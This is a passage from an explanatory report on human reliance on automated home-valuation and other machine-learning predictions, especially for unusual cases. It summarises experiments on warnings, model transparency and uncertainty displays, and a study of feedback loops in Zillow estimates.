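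IAAO therefore treats a very low COD as suspicious unless the homes are very similar or the market is very stable. The new draft raises the lowest expected COD from 5 to 10 percent for most types of property other than housing, according to IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies Summary of Changes* (2026). An analyst can also compare how much the valuations of sold and unsold homes have changed, or test the valuations only on sales made after the assessor set those values. An AVM developer needs the same precaution, because a model trained on a sale has already used its price.

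Independent appraisals can stand in for sale prices where unusual homes rarely sell, and IAAO accepts them for this purpose. A lender could choose 50 unusual homes at random from its books and have appraisers value them without seeing the model's figures. Random selection removes the bias toward homes that sell. Appraisals have errors of their own, so a gap of a few percent would mean little, but the lender could easily recognise a model that had valued most of the 50 near the town's average.

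## How people use predictions on unfamiliar cases

A flag or an error range protects a lender only if somebody acts on it, and many tools show neither. When a tool shows neither, its users have to notice errors on their own. The two largest experiments described here tested this on members of the US public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Appraisers and loan officers may behave differently.

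### Pricing apartments with a model's help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They all saw eight facts about each apartment, and all but a comparison group also saw a linear model's prediction.

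Some participants saw a model that used two of the eight facts, and others saw one that used all eight. Some saw the model's workings, meaning the weight it gave to each fact, and others saw only its answer. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the way the researchers presented the model. The two-fact model's predictions follow the formula

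price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This model explained 82 percent of the variance in prices, but it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in an apartment too small to need another one. To exploit this weakness, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model predicts a price of $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. It would predict $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom.

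In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, the model helped people estimate the prices of ordinary apartments. Across ten such apartments, participants without a model were off by $331,000 on average, compared with $232,000 to $248,000 for the groups with a model. Copying the displayed predictions would have reduced the error to about $165,000.

Participants estimated the price of a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and those who saw a model's prediction were less accurate than those who had no model. The apartment had sold for $649,000, but the prediction was $1.2 million or $1.1 million, depending on the model. Participants who saw a prediction still came closer to the sale price than the model did.

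On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who saw the workings corrected the model less. The researchers had expected the opposite, since the workings show how much the model adds for each bathroom. Participants who saw the two-fact model's workings gave an average price of $1.48 million, $20,000 below the prediction, while the other three groups' averages ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices. The group that saw the two-fact workings averaged $146,000, against a prediction of $150,000, and the others averaged $122,000 to $136,000.

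The effect of the workings disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model. They then saw its predictions and revised their own. The researchers measured the model's influence as

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

On average, participants moved between 0.55 and 0.64 of the way from their first guess to the prediction. At 0.6, a participant who first guessed $800,000 and then saw a prediction of $1.2 million would settle on $1.04 million. Another group saw the same predictions labelled as those of a human expert and followed them about as closely (0.61).

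Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing each apartment first made participants look at its details, while a screen full of weights distracted them. They tested this in the fourth experiment, with 800 participants. Half saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. The researchers added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

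| What participants saw | Average price, 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | Average price, 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workings, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| No workings, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Workings and warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Warning, no workings | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, participants who saw the workings corrected each price by about $110,000 less than those who didn't. With the warning, seeing the workings made no significant difference.

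But even warned participants stayed close to the model's prediction. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, and they took off only $230,000. The apartment is hypothetical, so it has no sale price, but if the extra bathrooms added nothing to its value, warned participants would still have overpriced it by about $450,000.

The message was also more reliable than a real check would be, because it appeared only on apartments that the model overpriced. The automatic checks described earlier flag many ordinary homes too, and users who see frequent false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

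None of this is evidence about cautious defaults, because the model was linear and its large errors on the unusual apartments were all overestimates.

### Whether people rely less on the model for unfamiliar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared familiar and unfamiliar cases directly. Two of their tasks used criminal records. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the third task, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

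The researchers trained linear classifiers on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows how people and classifiers each performed on their own.

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: classifier | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: classifier |
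| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| New crime within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people using the classifier did worse than the classifier alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was generally smaller, and it nearly closed in the two criminal-record tasks, but people using the classifier never did significantly better than it did alone. Much of the change came from the classifier getting worse. In the pretrial task, its accuracy fell by 13.4 points on unfamiliar defendants, while unaided people's accuracy fell by 5 points.

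In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the classifier's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was unfamiliar. The same drop occurred among participants who never saw a prediction, so at least part of it came from people and the classifier independently reaching different answers, not from people catching errors. On unfamiliar defendants, participants who saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than participants who had no help at any stage.

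Some participants could also change a defendant's age or record on the screen and see how the prediction changed. In principle, this lets a user carry out the input-change test described earlier. The interactive display did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with a fixed display, although participants in the criminal-record tasks were more likely to call the help useful.

The unfamiliar cases were only mildly unfamiliar, since a 24-year-old defendant is not very different from a 25-year-old. The researchers also chose the cut-offs to make the classifier's accuracy fall as much as possible, so the size of that fall is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

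*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on covariate shift in which participants relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases than for familiar ones. Making participants aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced this overreliance, but showing them charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help.

The two studies may be compatible, because a case unlike the model's training data can also be difficult for the person, who then has little basis for questioning the model's answer. This would fit the results of Liu and colleagues' profession task, in which participants agreed with the classifier slightly more often on the short biographies. The researchers suggest that these gave readers too little text to judge confidently for themselves. A loan officer who has never valued a grain mill may likewise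 rely on the software most in cases where it is least reliable.

### Warnings, endorsements and reasons for doubt

A user who distrusts every prediction equally can do more harm than one who accepts them all. Suppose a model values 95 ordinary homes correctly and overvalues five unusual ones by $300,000 each, for a total error of $1.5 million. A cautious reviewer who takes $50,000 off every valuation adds $4.75 million of error on the ordinary homes and removes only $250,000 on the unusual ones.

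*Warnings and Endorsements*, a paper in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, found a milder form of this behaviour in an online experiment. Participants' adjustments to the model's predictions differed too little between ordinary cases and outliers. The paper's remedy combines a warning on outliers with an endorsement of the model on ordinary cases. The endorsement matters because indiscriminate correction can do most of its harm on ordinary cases, as with the ordinary homes in the example.

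A tool can also show why a prediction is uncertain. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes that the recorded facts cannot explain, so data on more sales with the same fields would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar examples or from a poor model, and data on more sales of similar buildings could reduce it.

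Earlier experiments had mostly shown people only one of these two kinds of uncertainty or an undivided total, with mixed effects on their decisions. Holstein and colleagues designed two experiments with house-price estimates to separate the two kinds. One experiment labels the tool's uncertainty as one kind or the other, and the second shows participants the amount of each. The researchers also examine how people's prior beliefs about a price affect their use of the tool's advice.

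Such a display is useful only if the tool estimates epistemic uncertainty accurately. If the tool relied on an ensemble with the blind spot described earlier, it could show low epistemic uncertainty for the grain mill, and a lender could trust the valuation when an appraisal was most needed.

### How sellers and buyers respond to Zestimates

Participants in these experiments had little to lose from a bad estimate. In *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) studied people with far more at stake. They used updates to Zillow's algorithm that changed its home-value estimates, called Zestimates, for homes that had not changed. Listing and sale outcomes responded significantly to the estimates. In turn, after a home was listed or sold, the algorithm quickly updated its estimates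 for that home and comparable ones.

This creates a feedback loop in which an error could in principle sustain itself. An estimate that is too low leads to a low sale price, which then lowers the estimates of similar homes. But the researchers' simulations suggest that disturbances die out, because each step passes on only part of the previous change. If half of a $40,000 error in a Zestimate reaches the sale price, and half of that returns to later estimates, the error is $10,000 after one round, $2,500 after two and $625 after three. The researchers also examined the housing market after the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. The initial disturbance faded within a few months.

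The finding is evidence against lasting errors across a market, but an individual seller could still lose money. If the owner of the architect-designed house trusted its $440,000 valuation and sold for $600,000, the loss would be $300,000 even if later estimates recovered. The study's results are also averages over many homes, and an unusual home has few comparable sales that could correct its estimate before the owner sets an asking price.

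### Whether ordinary-looking errors escape notice

Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a wild figure. This is a claim about people, but their evidence comes from tests of models. The apartment experiments provide some indirect support. In the first one, the average selling price was $1.2 million, so a prediction of $1.5 million was unremarkable for the neighbourhood, though far too high for the apartment being priced. Participants mostly stayed close to the prediction. But everyone saw the same one, so the experiment can't show whether they would have corrected an outlandish prediction more.

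Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, offer a possible reason why people would miss ordinary-looking errors. They ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they know little about its accuracy. Without any such information, people judged the model partly by whether it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. A lender who has seen software give sensible valuations for hundreds of town houses could therefore trust its valuation of the mill too.

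An ordinary-looking prediction can still seem suspicious if it is far from what the user expects for that particular case. A valuation of $310,000 can look absurd to someone who has just walked through a mill with nine bathrooms. In pilot interviews that Liu and colleagues held with 15 people, participants tended to reject a prediction when the explanation for it contradicted their intuition. A user with no expectation of the mill's value lacks this reason to reject the prediction, so the ordinary figure is most likely to go unquestioned when an employee reads valuations from a list without looking at the homes.

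Asking users for their own estimate first would give them something to compare with the prediction, but they might still move too far toward a wrong one. Suppose an appraiser correctly prices the architect-designed house at $900,000, then sees a model's valuation of $350,000. If the appraiser's weight of advice were about 0.6, as was typical for participants using the apartment model, the revised estimate would be $570,000. An expert might give such an inaccurate valuation much less weight, but the apartment experiments did not include experts.

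The claim is still an inference, because these studies do not separate how ordinary a wrong answer looks from how large the error is. A valuation of $40 million for the mill is both more extreme than $310,000 and much further from the true value, and people might notice it for either reason. To test these separately, researchers could show participants a house worth $900,000 in a town where most homes sell for $200,000 to $500,000. One group would see a valuation of $350,000 and the other $1,450,000. Both are wrong by $550,000, but only the first is an ordinary price for the town. A second house, worth less than the town's average, would show whether people notice overvaluation more readily than undervaluation.
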